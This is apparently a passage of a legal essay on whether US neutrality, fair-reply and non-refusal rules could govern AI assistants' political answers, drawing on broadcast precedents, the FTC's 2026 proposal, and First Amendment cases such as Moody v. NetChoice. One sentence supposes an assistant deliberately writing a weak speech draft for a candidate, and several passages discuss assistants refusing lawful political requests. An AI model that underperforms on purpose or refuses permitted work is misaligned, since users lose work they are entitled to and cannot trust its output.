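The FTC's proposal concerns state law as much as developers' politics. Colorado's original AI Act broadly required AI companies to avoid outputs that might produce a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group even if nobody intended it. The state replaced the act in May 2026 with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land. The FTC thinks the new version has the same fault, because it could make an AI company liable when customers' use of its product leads to discriminatory results.

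The FTC reasons that a company facing such liability may alter its model's answers to reduce the risk, and that this deceives users who do not know about the change, even if the company is trying to obey Colorado law. In announcing the proposal, the FTC therefore concluded that a state law of this kind is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", meaning that federal law displaces it to that extent.

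Justice Frankfurter objected in *WDAY* that the station could obey both laws. His objection seems stronger here, because the FTC itself supplies a way to obey both. An AI company can adjust its model as Colorado requires and prominently tell users that it has done so. Sayyed makes this argument, and it is difficult to answer. The FTC could instead argue that Colorado's law obstructs section 5's purpose by pushing companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully, but a court would have to accept a very broad view of that purpose.

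Whether Colorado's law survives would matter less for political neutrality than the FTC's language suggests. The FTC's concern about Colorado centres on decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, so an assistant's answer about two Senate candidates would probably be the same either way.

### Buying, deceiving and commanding

Suppose a developer secretly trains its assistant to favour one party's health plans. The executive order allows federal agencies to reject that model, or to cancel a contract for it if the developer will not correct the slant. The government is acting as a customer, so a developer that does not want its business can ignore the terms. The terms might still affect ordinary users, because a slant that comes from training is present in every copy of the model, and a developer may find it cheaper to remove the slant for everyone than to train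 a separate version for the government. If the slant comes from a system prompt, however, the developer can give federal users one prompt and the public another.

The FTC's theory covers any company that markets AI to consumers, whether or not it sells to the government. But a developer could cure the violation with a prominent notice and keep the slant. As Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, deception law covers what a company claims about its model, not what the model tells people. The statement also would not bind anyone. The law firm BCLP describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency gives. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and prove each element of deception. The threat of an investigation might change companies' behaviour anyway, since defending one is expensive even for a company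 that expects to win.

Only a general requirement of neutrality would make political slant illegal even if the developer openly admitted it. Texas nearly enacted one. Early drafts of House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, would have barred AI systems that intentionally discriminate by political viewpoint. Legislators removed that provision before Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025.

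The act that Texas did pass, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of impairing people's constitutional rights. It does little to help a user who gets a slanted answer, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and a developer that slants its answers nearly always has other purposes too, such as making money.

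As far as the public record shows, the FTC's proposal has not become final policy. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC's notice in the Federal Register still had no effective date at the end of August. Many commenters opposed the proposal, and a group that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the commissioners to withdraw it (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

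### No duty to carry, and no shield

Unlike the no-censorship rule for broadcasters, the executive order, OMB's memorandum, GSA's clause and the FTC's proposal do not require an assistant to carry any candidate's message. A developer could satisfy the neutrality principle in each of them by declining all campaign work, regardless of party, but its assistant would then be no use to the Senate candidate's aide.

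Complying would not protect a developer from lawsuits either. GSA's June draft includes liability caps, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. But unlike the immunity in *WDAY*, a contract between GSA and a vendor cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. If an assistant falsely tells a voter that a candidate took money from an insurance company, the candidate can sue the developer, and the developer's compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles would not block the claim.

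## The case against government rules on what assistants say

An official enforcing a neutrality rule has to decide which answers are slanted. Suppose an assistant tells a user that one Senate candidate's health plan would leave two million more people uninsured than her rival's. The candidate complains that the answer is biased, and the developer says the math is right. If her party controls the agency that settles the dispute, the agency has a reason to side with her, and the developer has a reason to soften the assistant's future answers about her.

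Opponents of regulation doubt that careful drafting can remove this problem, so they would leave the choice to developers and users. A developer may well be biased, but it cannot fine a competitor that disagrees with it, and its users can leave. Opponents also object that if the law makes an assistant follow every criticism of a candidate with her side of the story, the developer has to publish something it did not choose to publish, even if it keeps every word of the criticism. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule of this kind for radio in 1969 and struck one down for newspapers five years later.

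### A right of reply on the radio and in print

On November 27, 1964, the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB broadcast a 15-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the losing Republican candidate in that month's presidential election. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free time to reply. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he paid.

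The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White began with the problem of interference: before 1927 the government had not controlled who used which frequency, and stations drowned each other out. Regulators had to license some applicants and turn others away, so a licensee held a privilege the law denied to everyone else. White concluded that the First Amendment did not protect "private censorship" by licensees. The broadcasters warned that stations would drop controversial subjects if covering them could mean having to give away airtime. White called that danger speculative but added that the Court could reconsider if experience proved him wrong.

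The newspaper case began in 1972, when Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, ran for the Florida House of Representatives. The Miami Herald published editorials against him and would not print his replies. A 1913 Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and in the same kind of type. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court struck the law down, again unanimously. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a compulsory reply uses money and space that the paper would have used for something else, and that a cautious editor might avoid the subject. He thought the law would intrude on the editor's job of choosing what to print even if a reply cost the paper nothing.

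Burger did not mention *Red Lion*, though he gave weight to the fear that White had dismissed there. Lawyers usually reconcile the two decisions by pointing to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies.

### Whether assistants are scarce

Tornillo's side had a scarcity argument too. Many American cities had only one daily newspaper, and few people could afford to start another. Burger set out this argument at length and still ruled for the Herald. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose the FTC's proposed statement on AI, point out that the Court was not persuaded by the argument that a few owners had monopolised public debate. The high cost of entry was therefore not enough to win the case. *Red Lion* relied on a physical limit, which the government managed by issuing licences.

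AI assistants are scarce in the way newspapers were, because chips, data and capital keep the number of leading developers small. Unlike radio stations on the same frequency, though, two assistants can answer the same question without interfering with each other. No agency allots a fixed number of permits, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model. If a court treats an assistant's answers as the developer's own speech, the developer looks much more like the Miami Herald than like the radio station WGCB.

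Supporters of regulation could cite the rule that cable operators must carry local television stations. The Supreme Court upheld it partly because an operator controlled the wire into the home and could cut a station off from subscribers. Someone who asks one assistant about everything may depend on it almost as heavily, but can open a rival assistant in a minute. The cable rule also applied regardless of the opinions a station expressed.

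The scarcity argument has also weakened for broadcasting. White observed in 1969 that new uses for the airwaves had kept pace with better technology, but by 2013 the average American household received 189 cable channels, and the internet had removed most of the remaining limits. Law professors Eugene Volokh, Jane Bambauer and Stuart Benjamin discuss whether today's Court would still let the government treat broadcasters differently in the Hoover Institution's *Equal Time Stephen Colbert and Future Political Broadcasting*. If the Court would not, a neutrality mandate for assistants would lose its most useful precedent.

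A right of reply would also work differently in an assistant. Cook wanted to answer Hargis himself, and White thought the FCC could reasonably prefer that to leaving the response to the station that had broadcast the attack. A candidate whom an assistant criticises is not in the conversation, so the model would have to write her reply, and the company she accuses of bias would be composing her defence. A legislature could let her supply the text in advance, but the assistant would then be carrying a third party's message, much as it would if it ran her advertisement.

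### The fairness doctrine, 1949 to 1987

*Red Lion* concerned one part of the fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report. The doctrine required stations to give adequate time to public issues and to air contrasting views on them. If nobody came forward to present the other side, the station had to find someone, and if no sponsor would pay, the station had to cover the cost. The station's managers usually chose the speaker and the format.

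From 1967, stricter rules governed personal attacks and endorsements. A station that aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial issue had a week to send that person a script, tape or summary and offer airtime to reply. If it endorsed a candidate in an editorial, it had 24 hours to notify the other candidates. News programmes and attacks by one candidate on another were exempt from the personal attack rule.

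The doctrine also closed a gap in section 315, which protects only candidates. White pointed out that without it, a station could have banned every candidate from the air and given its time to the supporters of one slate.

The FCC decided in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged the discussion it was meant to promote. Broadcasters had given the agency dozens of accounts of dropping or rejecting programmes, editorials and advertisements to avoid complaints. A station that aired a strong opinion risked legal fees and a demand for free time, while one that aired bland programmes seldom heard from the FCC. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August.

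Later changes in radio programming give some support to the FCC's view. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM stations with news, talk or other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995.

Defenders of the doctrine can reasonably reply that the broadcasters who described their own timidity wanted the rule gone, and that the FCC had rejected the great majority of complaints, often without asking the station to respond. Talk radio's growth also had other causes. Music listeners had been moving to FM, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national programmes cheap to distribute. Some commentators saw less news and public affairs programming overall after 1987, along with a great deal of conservative opinion that nobody on the same station answered. The doctrine probably did deter some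 opinionated programmes, but the evidence does not show how many, or whether listeners lost more from that than they gained from the replies it produced.

The evidence of political use is clearer, though none of it appears in the *Red Lion* opinion. In 1963 a committee supporting President Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty asked for free time on stations that had carried attacks on the treaty. One request led the FCC to rule that stations must air the other side at their own expense when no sponsor will pay. The journalist Fred Friendly later discovered that the Democratic National Committee had helped get Cook's book published by agreeing to buy 50,000 copies, and that Democrats had organised complaints against right-wing stations. Bill Ruder, a Kennedy official, told him that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" those broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue.

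Republicans saw the same opportunity. In October 1969, four months after *Red Lion*, the Nixon aide Jeb Magruder proposed that the FCC monitor the networks for bias to give the administration grounds for official complaints. During the Watergate investigation, people with ties to Nixon's campaign challenged the licences of two Florida television stations that belonged to the Washington Post's owner.

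### The FCC and ABC in 2026

The equal opportunities rule has outlasted the fairness doctrine, and the FCC under its chairman, Brendan Carr, has changed how it reads the rule's exemption for news interviews. On January 21, 2026, its Media Bureau announced that it would no longer presume late-night and daytime television talk shows qualify. The FCC had long interpreted the exemption broadly enough to include *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's radio programme, according to *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026). In February Carr confirmed that the agency was formally investigating *The View*, an ABC talk show that often features criticism of President Trump. He had earlier accused the show of giving airtime to Democratic candidates without offering the same to Republicans.

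A respectable legal argument supports the change. Congress exempted "bona fide" news interviews, and a comedian's chat with a candidate is not obviously one. In *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*, Columbus (2026) partly defends the FCC's reading, though he considers Carr a partisan. The FCC says the rule "encourages more speech", according to the Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* In *Carr's FCC ABCs*, Jacobson (2026) reports that Carr promised to "follow the facts and the law".

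ABC replied that the rule can produce less speech. More than 60 candidates were to appear on the ballot in California's primary for governor, and a programme that interviewed one of the few serious contenders could owe time to all the rest, so it would be easier to interview none of them. ABC also cited a 2002 decision in which the FCC had classified *The View* as exempt (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*).

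Other critics object mainly to the choice of targets. Section 315 applies equally to radio, where conservative talk shows are prominent, but the January guidance dealt with television. Carr said that television broadcasters had misread the FCC's earlier decisions and that radio stations had not, according to NewscastStudio's *FCC's selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026). Public Knowledge's *Equal Time, Unequal Enforcement* (2026) treats the distinction as a pretext for punishing programmes that Trump dislikes.

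Broadcasters changed their behaviour before the FCC had ruled on anything. In February the CBS host Stephen Colbert told viewers that his network had forbidden him to air an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, because of the new interpretation. *The View* has booked fewer candidates since that month, according to *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026). In September ABC's Jimmy Kimmel recorded an interview with Talarico that was kept off the air for fear of the FCC, according to Reason's *Equal Time Rule* page. These cases are better evidence of a chilling effect than most of what the FCC collected in 1985, because anyone can identify the missing interview and why it did not air. But the loss was smaller than it would have been in the 1960s, because Colbert's viewers could watch the interview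 online, where the equal opportunities rule does not apply.

Disney, which owns ABC, asked the FCC in May to declare that *The View* is a bona fide news interview programme. By early July the public had submitted more than 77,000 comments. The FCC does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

In a second, faster-moving dispute, the FCC in April ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early for renewal of their licences, which were not due for review until at least 2028. It had not used this power in more than fifty years, and had never used it against all of a network's stations at once, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026). The official reason was that Disney's diversity programmes might violate equal employment rules. Government lawyers repeated in September that the FCC needed more information for that investigation,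 as Jacobson (2026) reports in *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*. But the order came shortly after Trump called for Kimmel's firing over a joke.

Disney sued in August. On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal trial court in Washington, halted the FCC's early review of ABC's licences with a preliminary injunction. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the FCC had retaliated against protected speech, and that the threat of losing a licence could chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". "This is not a close case," she wrote. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she refused a broader order against all formal or informal pressure because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. The FCC called the part of the decision that favoured ABC "wrong on the facts and wrong on the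 law" and expects to win eventually. The injunction leaves open whether *The View* is a news programme.

Officials who want to press an AI developer about its political answers already have some means of doing so. Developers have no broadcast licences to lose, but they can lose federal contracts, a risk Anthropic faced in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the FTC can investigate them. A neutrality rule would also give officials a legal reason to apply pressure.

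### Objections to the FTC's statement

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF asked the FTC on July 31 to withdraw its proposed statement, which would treat undisclosed ideological steering of a model as deception. They argue that there is no unaltered model for a developer to go back to. After its initial training on text, a model is of little use until the developer teaches it how to answer questions, and that requires judgments about which answers are better. They also think that calling a whole language model "accurate", rather than a particular fact, makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

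The objection holds for whole models, but it is weaker against the FTC's main example, in which a developer trains a model to distort answers to factual questions. If an assistant gives the wrong figure for how many people a health plan would insure, the figure is wrong however the developer trained the model. The objection is much stronger when a user asks which plan is better, because answering requires weighing coverage against cost.

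The groups also argue that the FTC has taken a side in a political debate, because its examples of improper aims, correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", both belong to the same side. A later commission could apply the same theory to answers about climate science or vaccine safety, and the groups promise to oppose that equally. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer.

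The groups note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect. The FTC's own footnotes quote xAI advertising "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising a model trained to be safe, accurate and secure. These promises differ, which makes it hard to believe that consumers expect the same thing from every assistant. Still, few people choose an assistant by comparing slogans, so the quotations do not establish what users expect either.

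The FTC would let a company avoid liability through disclosure, but the groups consider this unconstitutional too. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A developer's notice that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither factual in that sense nor uncontroversial. The groups would accept some other requirements, such as a standard summary of a model's technical features or publication of its system prompt, because the prompt already exists and publishing it does not commit the developer to a new opinion. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favoured some transparency about system prompts. They would not yet require developers to publish benchmark scores, since many benchmarks do not reliably measure what they are supposed to.

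The groups would let the government demand the text of a developer's instructions, but not the developer's account of its own ideology. Bilal Sayyed, who also criticised the FTC's reasoning, would ask for more disclosure, because he wants users to know about any unexpected aims that designers gave a model. This difference matters most for slant that comes from training, which may not appear in the system prompt. Under the groups' approach, a developer could publish a neutral prompt and leave its users unaware of the slant.

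Someone can oppose neutrality rules without opposing every other rule. The groups concede that the government may generally set terms for the models it buys, which would leave much of the July 2025 executive order in place. In 2021, Volokh was open to requiring social media platforms to host content.

### Private power without public accountability

Supporters of regulation reply that someone will make these choices even without government rules. At each large developer, a few employees whom voters cannot remove decide which questions have a settled answer, which viewpoints deserve their best case, and when the assistant should decline. A candidate who thinks an answer is unfair usually has no legal remedy unless it is defamatory, and users will not switch assistants over a slant they have not noticed. Supporters also think the comparison with newspapers is too generous to developers, because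 Tornillo could read what the Herald published about him, while a candidate may never see what an assistant tells users.

Public Knowledge and its allies would use competition law to address concentration. That would help if more developers meant more variety. But competitors that train on similar text with similar methods may lean the same way, and competition cases take years.

Supporters can also point out that the courts restrained the FCC. ABC won its injunction about three months after it sued, and no comparable order is available against a developer that slants its answers. But ABC belongs to a company that can afford a long fight with its regulator, and the injunction came three weeks after the midterm elections, when the programmes had already turned candidates away. An agency that misuses a neutrality rule can slant every assistant on the market in the same direction, while a biased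 developer affects only its own.

That danger is greater when a rule requires more judgment. An official who enforces "ideological neutrality" must decide whether answers about health plans are fair. There is less room to reward friends when enforcing a duty to publish system prompts, or a ban on closing a lawful group's account because of its opinions. Even these rules are open to selective enforcement, as the equal opportunities rule has been, but a developer accused of breaking one could prove its innocence without persuading the official that its answers were fair.

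## Whether an assistant carries speech or makes it

A. C. Townley wrote his speech before WDAY broadcast it. Anyone could compare the script with the broadcast to see whether the station had cut something, and the Farmers Union knew whose words had injured it. The no-censorship rule depends on there being a finished message that somebody other than the carrier wrote. An assistant sometimes handles such a message and sometimes writes the message itself, often in the same conversation, so whether it resembles a station depends on what the user has asked it to do.

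### Five requests

The broadcasting rule is easiest to apply to a candidate's paid message shown beside an answer, because the campaign wrote the message and it can be labeled as the campaign's. Censorship would mean the same thing as it does for a station, including showing the advertisement only where few people will look.

Such a duty would currently cover little. OpenAI began testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, but it accepts no political ones. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising. Microsoft has shown advertisements in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023, but its advertising policy has long excluded candidates and parties. A law copying section 315 would let these companies keep refusing all candidates, so a legislature that wanted candidates' advertisements to run would also have to copy the reasonable access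 rule.

The duty would also cover only the advertisement itself. If a user reads the accusation and asks "is that true?", a no-censorship rule would not govern the assistant's reply, just as section 315 does not stop a station's reporters from disputing an advertisement the station has aired.

Suppose instead that a user asks what a Senate candidate would do about health care, and the assistant quotes two sentences from her website. The candidate wrote those sentences, but the assistant chose them and wrote the text around them. Censorship could mean misquoting her, dropping a clause that limits a promise, or never quoting her at all. A duty to quote accurately is coherent and fairly easy to check, but a duty to quote in full is unworkable because a voter who wants one line on each of ten candidates cannot use ten complete platforms. Broadcasting law likewise does not protect a candidate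 from editing when her speech is excerpted in a newscast.

A candidate who pastes in her own speech and asks for a tighter version is plainly its author. The assistant could censor her by refusing because of her message, or by softening an accusation when she had asked only for shorter sentences. A rule against unrequested changes of meaning would be coherent, since she has the original to compare. But she needs it less than Townley did. WDAY's audience would have heard only the cut version, whereas she reads the edited speech before anyone else does and can restore what the assistant removed. (Translation is an exception, because a campaign with no Spanish speaker cannot check the Spanish.)

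Editing can also become writing. If she asks for a punchier version and the assistant changes "he took the contractor's money before the vote" to "he sold his vote", the assistant has written the most damaging words in the speech.

When an aide types a one-line request for a speech about the donations, the aide supplies a purpose and the model writes nearly all the words. Politicians often deliver speeches that other people wrote, and the public treats the politician as the author because she chose to say them. This reasoning identifies the author once she has spoken, but it doesn't help when the model refuses, because she has nothing to adopt, or when it deliberately writes a weak draft, which looks much like an ordinary bad one.

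There is also no single text that the assistant would have produced without its developer's intervention. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, reports that on one day in April 2023 ChatGPT wrote him a false advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, but refused to write one making the same claim for chocolate brownies. Newer models may be more consistent, but they can still answer the same request in different words.

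For a request like the aide's, a "duty to carry" would require the assistant to write the content itself. A legislature could impose such a duty, but not simply by copying a rule that protects a speech somebody else has already written.

A duty to carry does not apply when a user asks an assistant whom to vote for, because any recommendation would come from the model and the developer's rules about when to recommend. Refusing to recommend a candidate is not censorship, because it suppresses nobody else's words.

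Real conversations mix these tasks. An aide may ask for a quotation from the rival's website, paste in a draft, and then ask for a new closing paragraph. A statute that required carriage for only some tasks would need a rule for classifying each exchange, and the developer would have to apply it in seconds.

### When governments may make a host accommodate speech

The U.S. Supreme Court has several times let a government make an unwilling host accommodate other people's speech. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), high school students were collecting signatures in a California shopping centre against a United Nations resolution on Zionism when a guard told them to leave. California's highest court ruled that the state constitution protected the students. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this did not violate the owner's freedom of speech, because shoppers were unlikely to mistake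 the students' opinions for his, the state had not chosen the message, and he could put up a sign disowning it.

*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which the Court decided in two stages in 1994 and 1997, concerned a rule requiring larger cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. The Court accepted that cable operators are speakers, since they choose which channels to offer. But the rule did not depend on what any station said, and viewers were used to cable companies relaying stations whose views the companies did not share. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

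In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress had made their universities' federal funding depend on giving military recruiters the same access as other employers, and the Court unanimously upheld the condition. The schools had to send emails and post notices telling students where to find the recruiter. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that this was compelled speech, but considered it incidental to giving recruiters access.

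A labelled campaign advertisement fits these decisions fairly well. The attack speech does not, because writing it is the service itself, while the law schools' notices were incidental to another service. Even advertisements fit imperfectly, since a rule that favours candidates' messages over everyone else's depends on content in a way the cable rule did not.

The Court has ruled the other way when the host is composing something of its own. In *Hurley* (1995) it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group, and in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) it held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides in *303 Creative* had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide how much creative work makes a product expressive, which is what people dispute about assistants.

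### Texas's law and *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021, Texas passed House Bill 20, which barred social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing, demoting or otherwise "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the Texas law together with a Florida law and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered.

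All nine justices agreed on that step, but a majority went further. Bhagwat counts six justices who accepted that platforms have editorial rights, and five who said platforms exercise those rights when they decide what to carry, block or promote on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The five also rejected Texas's aim of correcting a supposed bias against conservatives. A neutrality mandate for assistants would have much the same aim, so this part of the opinion is a serious obstacle to one. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, concedes that the discussion was not strictly necessary to the result. Still, the majority wrote it to guide the lower courts, which are unlikely to ignore it.

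Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, giving them what they appear to want without regard to any independent content standards. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, takes this to mean that assistants may have weaker protection, because they mostly respond to prompts. But OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's instructions for Claude are independent content standards of the kind those feeds lack.

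Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised a harder problem in a separate opinion. If engineers write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice. But suppose a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and a large language model determines which posts those are. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice.

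Whether an assistant carries speech or makes it may depend on whether the question is about its words or the rules behind them. Although nobody at OpenAI chose the wording of a particular attack speech or an answer about a county judge, people there did choose the rule that campaigns may use ChatGPT to draft speeches but not for mass emails. A non-refusal mandate would override that rule, and a neutrality mandate would replace the company's instructions on contested topics. Both would mainly affect decisions people made deliberately, so a developer could share Barrett's doubts about machine-written sentences and still object to either law.

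Özden, then a law student at Cornell, develops a similar argument from *303 Creative* in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*. Özden finds the expression in Anthropic's writing of the "constitution", the document of values on which it trains Claude, and in the judgments its researchers make during training, such as whether the model refuses too much. The argument does not depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech.

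Özden admits that this protection could have a serious drawback, since a law against training civilian robots to kill people would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But without any protection for training, Congress could require every model to support the sitting president's policies. Özden suggests that legislators could often avoid the problem by regulating what a machine does, which would leave the company free to comply by adding a filter or a mechanical lock. That approach would not work for a non-refusal mandate, because a filter can't supply an answer that the model's training leads it to withhold.

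### What courts have made of model output

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to role-playing characters on the company's Character.AI app. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Florida, refused, and she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Courthouse News quotes her as saying the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

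The title of a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), goes further than the order. Conway left open "at this stage" whether the chatbot's output is speech, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. She still let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

The company's own arguments contributed to this odd result. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman criticises the defendants for being vague about who had published the words. He thinks they gave up some of their strongest arguments by not relying more directly on their own speech rights as companies. They may have avoided doing so because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own is easier to blame for them.

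Garcia's lawyers argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human's intent to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the lawyers relied partly on a case about Blackie the Talking Cat, in which judges declined to recognise a cat's freedom of speech. The comparison does not fit because, as Goldman notes, Garcia sued two companies, not the chatbot.

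Character Technologies, supported by a free speech group, asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case later settled, so it produced no appellate ruling on the question. A trial judge's refusal to dismiss a suit does not bind other courts, and a teenager's use of a role-playing app is very different from an assistant's answer about a Senate race.

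In July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has urged a federal court to reject that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on it.

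Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, has claimed authorship much more openly. In April 2026 it challenged Colorado's original AI Act. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI treats Grok's output as its own speech and argues that Colorado would force Grok to adopt the state's views on racial justice. xAI also describes Grok as answering only to evidence and reason. This is in slight tension with the claim that Grok's answers are xAI's expression, though newspapers routinely make both claims about their own work.

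Colorado replaced the act the following month, so the complaint is better evidence of what developers will argue than of what judges will accept. Masnick and Gellis write in *strict scrutiny* that xAI brought another First Amendment challenge in July, this time to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs.

A recent ruling on social media may matter more. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the state's rules on personalised feeds, part of a law meant to protect children from addictive apps (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). TikTok, Meta and YouTube had argued that the rules burdened their own speech and their users'. Techdirt, which criticised the order in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), reads it as protecting a platform's decision to block a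 post but not its decision to recommend one. If other courts applied that distinction to assistants, developers might find their refusals easier to defend than their answers. A non-refusal mandate would then be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a neutrality mandate.

### Developers, users or nobody

Sunstein, Barthold and Thayer all start from the fact that a model is not a person. They disagree about which people, if any, can object when a government regulates what the model writes.

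Sunstein thinks much depends on how people use the system. If a user prompts a model for text and the government bans the text because it criticises the president, the government is regulating the user, and AI is "the person's instrument". Developers may count as speakers too, but less so as a system acts more independently; he doubts, for example, that silencing Frankenstein's monster would violate Dr Frankenstein's rights.

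When a machine speaks without human direction, Sunstein turns to the rights of readers and listeners. He cites *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court recognised that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him but let the government keep him out.

Barthold, who also puts readers first, thinks that case favors neither side. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports his argument better. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read a foreign government's propaganda, they may also read what a model writes.

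Barthold also argues that developers have a right of their own, based on their choice of training data, training objectives and guardrails. He thinks courts could never decide how much human choice is enough, and points out that Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. The example is a good argument against requiring control of every detail. But Pollock could look at the finished canvas before he sold it, whereas developers don't see most answers before users do.

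Thayer comes closest to the position that nobody has a strong claim. He regards chatbots as responsive tools with limited protection, and writes that a chatbot is no more a public square than a child's diary is. The comparison does little to support limited protection, because a government that dictated what people wrote in their diaries would plainly violate the First Amendment. He proposes modest measures to protect children: user accounts, age checks, parental controls and disclosures. He also advises legislators to avoid restrictions based on content and not to use "deception" as a pretext for making companies state political conclusions, which offers little support for a neutrality mandate.

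Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, takes a harder line in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), calling a chatbot's output "purely a process of statistical correlation" that does not communicate anyone's thoughts. Becca Branum, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, replies in the same article that if output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Her objection seems decisive against the view that nobody has rights in chatbot output. It does not show whether those rights belong to users or developers, which would affect which laws they block.

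A neutrality mandate would infringe users' right to receive information if it stopped an assistant from writing the one-sided speech they had asked for. A non-refusal mandate would not obviously infringe that right, because it would give users more of what they ask for. The right wouldn't oblige a developer to answer, however, since the First Amendment restrains only governments. A developer's right to decide what its product will write would count against both mandates, so supporters of compulsory service would be better off if courts recognized only the users' right.

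Courts may well decide that an assistant's design is only partly expressive. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. A judge who agreed would have to examine a model's design piece by piece. Anthropic's written instruction to make the best case for most viewpoints would probably count as expressive, while a limit on the length of answers probably would not.

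### What would settle the matter

Damages suits like Garcia's may never produce the necessary ruling, because courts can often decide them on other grounds, such as whether the chatbot caused the harm. A clearer test would be a developer's challenge to a law that barred it from refusing lawful political requests from adults. The developer would need to show in detail how its rules and training produced particular refusals, because the Supreme Court in *Moody* faulted the lower courts for ruling without that kind of detail.

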